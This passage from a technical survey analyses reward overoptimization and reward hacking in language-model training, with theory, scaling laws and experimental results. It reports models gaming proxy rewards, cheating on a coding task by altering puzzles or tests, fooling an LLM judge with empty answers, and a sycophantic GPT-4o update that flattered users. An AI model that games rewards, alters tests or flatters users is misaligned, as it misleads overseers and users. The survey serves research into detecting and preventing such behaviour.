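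In this example, raising the cutoff further would improve quality again, because the better responses among the overrated ones score higher. Quality may not recover if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to the starting average as the cutoff rises. If the error is independent but its tail falls fast enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound.

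Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Suppose one response in $t^3$ scores above $t$. If a policy raised the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its average score would rise by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If it instead raised the share scoring above a million to one in a million, the average would rise by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.00003. Raising the average of a normally distributed score by 1.5 standard deviations requires a divergence of about 1.1.

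A penalty that is more sensitive to large changes in probability closes this loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, whose order-2 version is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the example, this order-2 divergence is 6.9 at a cutoff of 1,000 and 13.8 at a cutoff of a million, so more extreme exploits receive a larger penalty. In tests that included artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

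Ordinary reward models may not need this protection. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token strings. The best string scored only 1.9 points above average, so using it in 1% of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The string was so improbable that using it this often would require a KL divergence of 13.

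If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why gold rewards fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. For example, suppose the reward model makes random errors that average zero, but only on middling answers. The highest scores will then go to middling answers, and selecting more strongly for reward cannot raise quality above that range.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two kinds of dependence between quality and error. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. Quality then keeps rising with the score, however they are correlated. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest on the worst responses, and selecting for high scores drives quality to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi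 and Hoang, 2024) had called such harm the strong form of Goodhart's law, and used the weak form for cases where further optimization is useless but not harmful.

### Best-of-n sampling and the 2022 scaling law

Best-of-$n$ sampling selects without training. The reference policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the winner's rank, as a fraction $u$ between 0 and 1, has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

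$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the original policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the policy has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the samples almost never repeat.

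Gao and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to offline training, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, it followed $d\,(a-b\,d)$, with different constants. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

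$$d_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad d_{\text{RL}}=e^{a/b-1}$$

The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked for best-of-$n$ sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near zero, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support, because they chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so overoptimization set in later. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

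Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same proxy reward, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model in which comparisons reveal nothing about responses they leave out. The policy then has to choose among the compared responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

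$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much above $\log(pM)$ cannot raise this ceiling. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the peak gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This curve explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The bound limits how much quality can improve but does not predict that it will fall. The experiments also did not train a policy, since all 8,192 responses per prompt came from the fixed reference policy.

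### What a finite run can find

As with "Splendid", the exact optimum multiplies an exploit's odds by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is how much more reward the exploit earns than other responses. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 responses, the gain is 2 points and $\beta=0.2$. The odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy uses the exploit in 96% of its responses. A batch of 512 responses from the reference policy has a 40% chance of containing the exploit, so a run would almost certainly sample it within about ten updates.

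Now suppose the reference policy produces the exploit once in a billion responses and $g/\beta=30$. The optimal policy uses this exploit even more often, in over 99.9% of its responses. But if the exploit's probability stayed at its starting level, only about one run in 10,000 would sample it in 200 batches of 512 responses. A run that never samples the exploit cannot reinforce it directly, however large the reward.

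The optimal policy favours an exploit when its starting probability is above $e^{-g/\beta}$. A run that draws $N$ responses will probably miss it if that probability is well below $1/N$. With $g/\beta=30$ and 200 batches, the two limits are about one in ten trillion and one in 100,000. A finite run will therefore find less than theorems about optimal policies imply. The heavy-tailed example has the same limitation, because the exploits that add the least KL divergence are also the rarest.

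The optimum is a better guide for common exploits. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the most overrated response starts with a probability of 2%, so a group of 16 samples would contain it 28% of the time.

An experiment with a flawed automatic test suggests that the starting policy strongly affects whether reinforcement learning finds an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as code files, and the models could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by altering the puzzle or its test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began,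 but several soon learned to, and one ended up cheating on over 96% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat, so a few examples do not guarantee that a run will find and reinforce the exploit.

### Exploits that pay off in parts

Training can reach a very rare exploit if partial versions of it also earn reward. Suppose the one-in-a-billion exploit combines three independent phrases, each of which appears in one response in 1,000. If the reward model rewards only the full combination, the policy will almost certainly never find it. But if each phrase earns a third of the reward, each has a starting probability of 0.001 and a $g/\beta$ of 10, as in the first example. Training can then find and reinforce the phrases separately, and once they are all common, the full combination is common too.

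The 2,000-word router answer could arise in the same way. The reference policy might never write one, but it sometimes writes an answer slightly longer than usual. If the reward model scores that answer higher, training makes the policy's typical answer longer, and the next batch contains answers that are longer still. Best-of-$n$ cannot build up length this way because all its samples come from the unchanged reference policy.

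In experiments by Ono and colleagues, ordinary online training went beyond a KL divergence of 100. By the formula above, best-of-$n$ would need about $e^{101}$ samples to reach that divergence. The number of samples in a run therefore limits how far the policy can move in a single update but not its total movement over many updates.

### Brakes on the loop

A KL penalty in effect subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each response's score. This term is zero at the start of training, so it does not stop the policy from finding an exploit or from reinforcing it the first time. The penalty grows as the exploit becomes more common. In the first example, with $\beta=0.2$, it is about 0.8 points when the exploit appears in 5% of responses, still well below the exploit's 2-point advantage. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would hold the exploit to 0.7% of responses even at the optimum. But it would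 impose the same limit on an equally rare response that really was two points better, because the penalty does not depend on why a response scores well.

Early stopping gives the policy fewer chances to find an exploit and less time to reinforce it. Choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality besides the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward at a given KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

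Ono and colleagues instead change how much each response counts in the update. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of a response's advantage. A typical reward model computes its score in the last layer as a weighted sum of internal features. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of response $j$ and $\bar h$ is the group's average, the smallest change to the weights that flips the sign has size

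$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

The method multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the "Splendid" answer has an advantage of 1.75 and lies 7 units from the group's average features, so its $\Delta$ is 0.25. An ordinary good answer has an advantage of 0.5 and lies 1 unit away, so its $\Delta$ is 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the good answer keeps 40% of its advantage, while the "Splendid" answer gets a multiplier of −0.2, so the update makes it less likely. An unusual response therefore needs a larger advantage than an ordinary one before the policy learns to repeat it.

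The method sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen share of responses has its sign reversed. In tests with Pythia 1B, this share was 40%. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary online training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
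| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Ordinary training made both models worse on the instruction-following task, and SignCert-PO prevented this. On summaries, SignCert-PO helped the weakest model most and made little difference to the two Qwen models. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using win rates scored by the gold judge, so a developer without such a judge might see smaller gains.

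SignCert-PO does not replace other limits on optimization, such as the KL penalty. With a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. With a stronger penalty, SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached at any point, so it did better than even perfectly timed early stopping.

In tests with Pythia 1B, the benefit was largest when the reward model was trained on 116,000 pairs, the smallest dataset tried, and shrank as the number of pairs grew. This is consistent with the method mainly correcting errors where data are scarce. It probably does less against an inherited preference for length, because a small change to the reward model's weights is unlikely to reverse a preference supported by thousands of pairs.

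## Exploits recorded in online training and where each came from

Finding out whether a policy inherited an exploit or discovered it requires counting how often the behaviour occurs in the preferred and rejected responses that trained the reward model. Published accounts of reward hacking usually describe the behaviour and the damage in detail but leave out this count, so readers have to infer the origin from whatever else the developers published.

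### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For clinical counselling, the reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' judgements. For short stories, they used a public reward model from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), trained on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, with the story that had more upvotes in each pair treated as the preferred one.

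Two benchmarks, both scored by a language model, measured quality. MindEval rates simulated conversations with patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100. Both scores rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. MindEval fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end of training, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

By the end of training, about 60% of sampled counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every sampled story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. That criterion's score fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 over the last quarter of training, while the other four each fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

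Baldo and colleagues point out that opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless in itself and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. The reward model scores one reply at a time, so it cannot detect that the policy opens most conversations the same way.

Showing the reward model more of the conversation did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The MindEval score again rose and then fell.

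Baldo and colleagues do not report how often either word occurred in preferred and rejected responses, so the origin of both habits is unproven. The counselling data are private, but anyone could check the stories. If "galactic" occurs in 1% of them, about 870 pairs would contain it in exactly one story, or somewhat fewer because stories written for the same prompt often share a setting. If readers ignored the word, the story containing it should win between about 47% and 53% of those pairs, so a win rate of 55% would be more than chance would be likely to produce.

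The word may also reflect a broader preference for plots with cosmic stakes. High-scoring stories in training often had them, as in one about a sheep that keeps continents from being destroyed. If Reddit readers upvote such plots, the policy could have inherited their preference and expressed it through that one word. When Fein, Russo and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they noticed that winners often had a surprising twist or a joke, but they did not mention grand settings.

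Very long stories are a better candidate for a discovered exploit. Many of the high-scoring stories ran to more than 2,000 words, with repeated confrontations and several epilogues. Fein, Russo and colleagues had removed every story above 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, from the training data. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65.25% of the time, so they also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The training data therefore contained no stories of that length and no overall advantage for longer ones. Length could still have predicted success within particular kinds of story, because the pairs were balanced only across the whole dataset.

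Some high-scoring stories also contained stray foreign characters and broken phrases. People rarely post such text, so the reward model probably had no examples to learn a penalty from. These stories may have scored well for other reasons, so the model did not necessarily reward the garbled text itself.

There was already evidence that the reward model was less reliable on machine-written stories. It agreed with readers on 78% of held-out pairs of human stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues then had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked people to compare the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. People chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%, although the two should have been easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair.

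### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties for undesirable behaviours as they appear. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether training is about to reinforce them. If it finds a flaw in high-scoring responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description of that flaw. A smaller model then checks every new response against all the active descriptions. The training reward becomes

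$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.5\,n_t(x,y)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of penalties that the response triggers at step $t$. A penalty expires when no sampled response triggers it any more.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.3 extra points to replies that open with "Okay". With the 0.5-point penalty, that opening loses 0.2 points overall, so training makes it rarer. If the bonus were 0.8 points, the opening would still gain 0.3 and keep spreading. Even a large enough penalty may not remove the behaviour completely, because updates are weaker when a behaviour is rare, whether it is disappearing or just starting to spread. In the counselling run, the most common behaviours persisted at low rates until the end.

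The method cannot act before an exploit appears. "Okay" spread just as fast in the penalized run until a penalty covered it, probably the one GLM 5.2 wrote at step 47 against openings such as "Okay, so". If a behaviour occurs independently in 1% of responses, a sample of this size has about a 4% chance of showing it for two different prompts, and at 5% the chance is 47%.

Even so, the penalties helped considerably. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the story score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The counselling run had produced 20 penalties by the end. On new prompts, the policy trained without penalties averaged more than four of the 20 penalized behaviours per reply, while the policy trained with them averaged fewer than two.

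GLM 5.2 also judged both benchmarks, so the penalties might have trained the policy to suit that judge. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same counselling conversations. Both rated the penalized policy higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. The paper does not report the same check for stories.

### Why retraining the reward model did not end the hacking

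The penalties produced a list of exploits, with examples of each, that could be used to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new counselling pairs from responses generated in training. The preferred response in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected response was to the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original data, fitted a new reward model and trained a fresh policy against it.

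MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward climbed. Most of the behaviours Dynalize found in this run were new, though a few, such as asking several questions at once, were on both lists. The reward model's test accuracy had barely changed, at 78.61% compared with 78.48%, so it did not indicate the decline in MindEval scores.

The way the new pairs were built suggests two reasons for the failure. No psychologist compared the new responses, and the old reward model helped choose the winners. Any behaviour that the old model overrated and the list did not cover was therefore probably more common among winners than losers, so the new reward model could inherit those errors from its training data.

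The correction may also have introduced a bias toward short replies. Many of the original 20 penalties targeted padding, such as long restatements and unrequested explanations, so the new winners were probably shorter and plainer. One of the new exploits was extreme brevity, including replies that ended a conversation with a single word such as "Night." If the reward model learned to favour short replies from the new pairs, the second policy inherited this exploit from data meant to remove earlier ones. Baldo and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they could do so by comparing the lengths of the winners and losers in the new pairs.

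### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed product involved a reward based partly on user ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

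OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Scores on its evaluation datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had flagged sycophancy specifically, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring the released model, and the company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

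The ratings themselves were probably part of the cause. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the trial with users supports this explanation. If training had found answers that scored well only because a model of user ratings was wrong, real users should have disliked them. Their overall response was favourable, so the reward may have captured what users approved of fairly well. The trial is weak evidence, however, because users may have liked other parts of the update. Short-term approval was the wrong target, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

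What the policy learns depends on both the bias in the user ratings and the weight those ratings receive. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points overall, and training suppresses it. If the same scores are weighted 0.6 and 0.4, flattery gains 0.2 points, and training reinforces it.

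The most likely explanation is therefore an inherited preference for agreement that became harmful when the balance of rewards changed. OpenAI has not published the ratings or the weights, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because its failure modes are poorly understood.

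### Summaries that begged for help

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could trust a reward model, they trained policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

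At a KL divergence of about 250, the policy wrote long, misspelled summaries that followed almost the same template for every post. One post was about a broken fridge, another about a roommate who kept a guest's rent, and a third about a replacement worker who watched Netflix all day. All three summaries included a complaint that someone had rejected a "reasonable compromise" and ended with a plea for help, often with the words "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

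Stiennon and colleagues also described in unusual detail where the reward model's data came from. Most of its roughly 47,000 comparisons involved summaries written by humans or by models trained only to imitate them. About 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, whose KL divergence was only 1.8. The most strongly optimized source in the data, best-of-63 sampling, had a divergence of 3.2. The annotators had therefore seen nothing like the output at a divergence of 250, and they are unlikely to have rewarded its misspellings.

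The request for help has a more plausible source in the data. Many of the posts asked for advice, and the annotators' instructions said that a summary should serve the same purpose as the post, so ending with a question often made a summary better. Stiennon and colleagues tested a case where it did not, by adding "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one in the overoptimization experiment, scored the version with the added question higher about 66% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so about 25% of the time.

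The larger reward model had a similar bias toward length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. The policy therefore seems to have exploited both preferences that were often right on ordinary summaries and errors that appeared only on summaries very unlike them. Counting the closing questions in the published comparisons would show how much of "pls halp" came from the labels.

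### Empty answers that a judge accepts

Some developers replace the reward model with a judge, a language model that compares an answer with a reference solution and decides whether the answer is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these as correct. The researchers noticed the exploit because training had visibly collapsed.

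The judge was a general-purpose model that no one had trained on preference pairs for the task, so the exploit did not depend on such pairs favoring empty answers. The judge's errors may still have come from its own training, but the paper does not trace their source.

A judge's mistakes are not enough to predict which exploit a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, took 14 kinds of nearly empty answer and measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to calculate each exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start.

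The original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step, and no exploit spread in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on data that included empty answers at different rates. In the 12 main runs where an exploit then spread, the first exploit to spread was always the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the answer the judge accepted most often.

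A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned by other researchers to check answers, was more accurate on ordinary responses than the original model. But it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Fine-tuning may have introduced the weakness, though the two judges also used different prompts.

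Lyu and colleagues found that exploits spread only on hard problems. Their version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, and that response is an empty answer, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5, so an empty answer gains little over a correct one.

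In four further runs, a rule rejected one kind of empty answer, and each time the policy learned a different kind. Something similar happened when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model. Exposure predicted which kind the policy would learn in three of the four runs. Exposure does not predict what happens later, because once an exploit fills most of a group, an alternative can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In several runs, a second exploit with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first.

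### How a rare preference can look like a discovery

None of these accounts reports how often responses showing the exploited behaviour were preferred in the preference data. This omission is so common that even surveys classify exploits by criteria other than origin. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort them by whether they act on surface features, reasoning, the evaluator or the surrounding software. Researchers who first notice a behaviour during training can easily assume that it originated there.

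A preference too rare for anyone to notice can have the same effect. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 replies in a dataset of 30,000 pairs. About 60 pairs contain it in only one reply, and annotators prefer that reply in 36 of them. This could easily be chance, since a phrase that annotators ignored would win at least 36 times in about 8% of such datasets. But a reward model that fits the 60% win rate gives the phrase an extra 0.4 points. If the reference policy also uses the phrase once in 1,000 replies, the optimal policy uses it in about 5% of replies at $\beta=0.1$ and in 77% at $\beta=0.05$.

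The phrase would seem new during training, even though the data contained a weak preference for it from the start. Many exploits that researchers call discovered may have begun this way, possibly including "Okay" and "galactic."

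## The same preference data under offline and online training

A single training run rarely shows whether an exploit came from the data or from the training method. Experiments that train offline and online on the same preference pairs are better evidence. They suggest that training against a live reward model is not always riskier than offline training, but they also show that online training can amplify biases already in the data.

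### Equal data and equal KL divergence

Tang and colleagues used four open datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each one they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model, which compares two responses directly, and used it to relabel every pair. The offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. The online policy trained on its own responses, with labels from a proxy model fitted to the same relabelled pairs. The two policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and both policies used the IPO loss.

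Tang and colleagues also used the gold model to evaluate the results, comparing each policy's answers with those of a strong baseline trained online against the gold model. They plotted win rates against KL divergence from the starting policy. They used one group of settings for online training but pooled offline runs with different learning rates, penalties and durations, so offline training had more chances to do well.

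Under both offline and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the best win rates was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The paper shows these gaps as curves and gives no single number for their size.

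*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* cites this experiment as showing that offline methods degrade more. Tang and colleagues conclude only that online training reaches a higher peak and performs better at a given KL divergence, which could both be true without a steeper decline offline. This narrower result is still informative, because the online policy performed better even though it had an imperfect proxy to exploit.

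However, like the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, this one reveals little about exploits inherited from human annotators, because the gold model was trained on their choices and probably shares their biases. The proxy and gold models also belong to the same family, so they may share some errors on unusual responses. The measured decline therefore includes only damage that lowers the gold model's scores.

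### Why online training did better

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, with the proxy's labels. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy sees the same data at the same points. When they shuffled the pairs, offline training did little better than on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

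The timing of a label therefore matters as well as its content. Suppose the support assistant starts telling customers to buy a new router halfway through training. A label against that answer is most useful at that point. If shuffling moves the label to the start, it discourages an answer the assistant almost never gives yet, and no such label may remain when the assistant starts giving it.

Training offline on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the gold model to label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, which suggests that a policy learns more from comparisons that involve responses it is likely to generate.

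The proxy ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward did, but this third possible explanation did not account for the gap. Offline policies that ranked more of the dataset's pairs correctly did not write noticeably better answers, and online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked those pairs no better than chance.

The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Discovered exploits arise under this condition, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy partly explains the decline in online win rates. But the proxy remained more accurate on the new responses than either policy's implicit reward, so its labels could still correct many mistakes.

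Results were more mixed with a loss that simply trained policies to imitate the better response in each pair. Online training kept its lead on summaries and helpfulness but not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage could account for most of the gap. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters.

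None of the five explanations accounts for all the results. The most consistent finding is that training works better on responses close to those the current policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell most in offline runs, which is consistent with offline extrapolation but does not prove it.

### The KL penalty and the reward model

Unlike DPO, online training also usually computes a KL penalty on the policy's own responses and uses a separate reward model. Either difference could help even without fresh labels.

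*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example of the KL penalty's effect. As in the earlier example with three responses, a policy can minimize the DPO loss even if, 90% of the time, it gives a response that isn't in the preference data. The reference policy never produces that response, so the KL penalty would be infinite and PPO would not learn this policy.

Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the protection is weaker in practice. A large enough error in the reward can still outweigh the penalty, as in the "Splendid" example.

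Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, studied the effect of a separate reward model without any online training. They first fitted a reward model $r$ to the preference pairs. They then trained the policy on the same pairs to match the reward model's score differences, using the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-z\big)^2\Big]$$

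where $z$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. If the reward model scores one router answer 1.4 points above the other, training stops widening the gap at 1.4. DPO has no such stopping point for a pair with a single label, and a larger $\beta$ only slows the growth of the gap.

The difference can matter for responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple policy that ignores word order, trained with DPO on one pair of equally long responses. Training moves probability from the preferred response toward a string that repeats a single word, the word whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. Real language models are much more complex, but the example shows how training on a useful difference between two answers can make a useless third answer more likely.

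To test robustness to a length bias, Fisch and colleagues trained a gold reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the data. The longer summary won 61% of the relabelled pairs in which the lengths clearly differed. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. This changed which pairs the policies saw, but each label still matched the gold model's judgement.

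Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that learned from a reward model beat DPO and IPO. This was the harder setting, because the gold model tended to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, learning from a single reward model worked best.

The single reward model probably did better than DPO because it gave the policy finite, smoother targets. Both learned from the same skewed pairs, so better data does not explain the difference. Another version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, and matched the policy to whichever one fitted it best. When short summaries usually won in the training data, the best fit was often a reward model trained mostly on pairs where long ones won. This version did best on the data that favoured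 short summaries, but building it required knowing that length was the feature to vary.

These results suggest that some of online training's advantage over DPO may come from simply having a reward model. That cannot fully explain Tang and colleagues' results, because their shuffled data kept the proxy's labels and their loss already had a finite target. Fisch and colleagues did not train a policy online, so their experiment does not show whether a live reward model would have amplified the length bias.

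### Length under PPO and DPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in online training came from longer answers. They trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions.

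"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band. A gain within a band cannot come from answers moving into longer bands. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The paper also trained models offline with DPO on the same datasets, which allows a rough comparison with online training.

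| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

PPO lengthened answers more than DPO on all three datasets. The comparison does not match the two methods on KL divergence, so the difference may arise only because PPO moved further from the starting policy. On Stack, the limit of about 256 tokens also left little room for the methods to differ in length, and may be one reason that length explains less of the reward gain there.

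The measure is approximate. On WebGPT and Stack, answers from before and after PPO had few lengths in common, so many length bands contained mostly one kind of answer. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. Length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, leaving 15.1% and 19.1% unexplained, but on Stack it left 56.5% unexplained.

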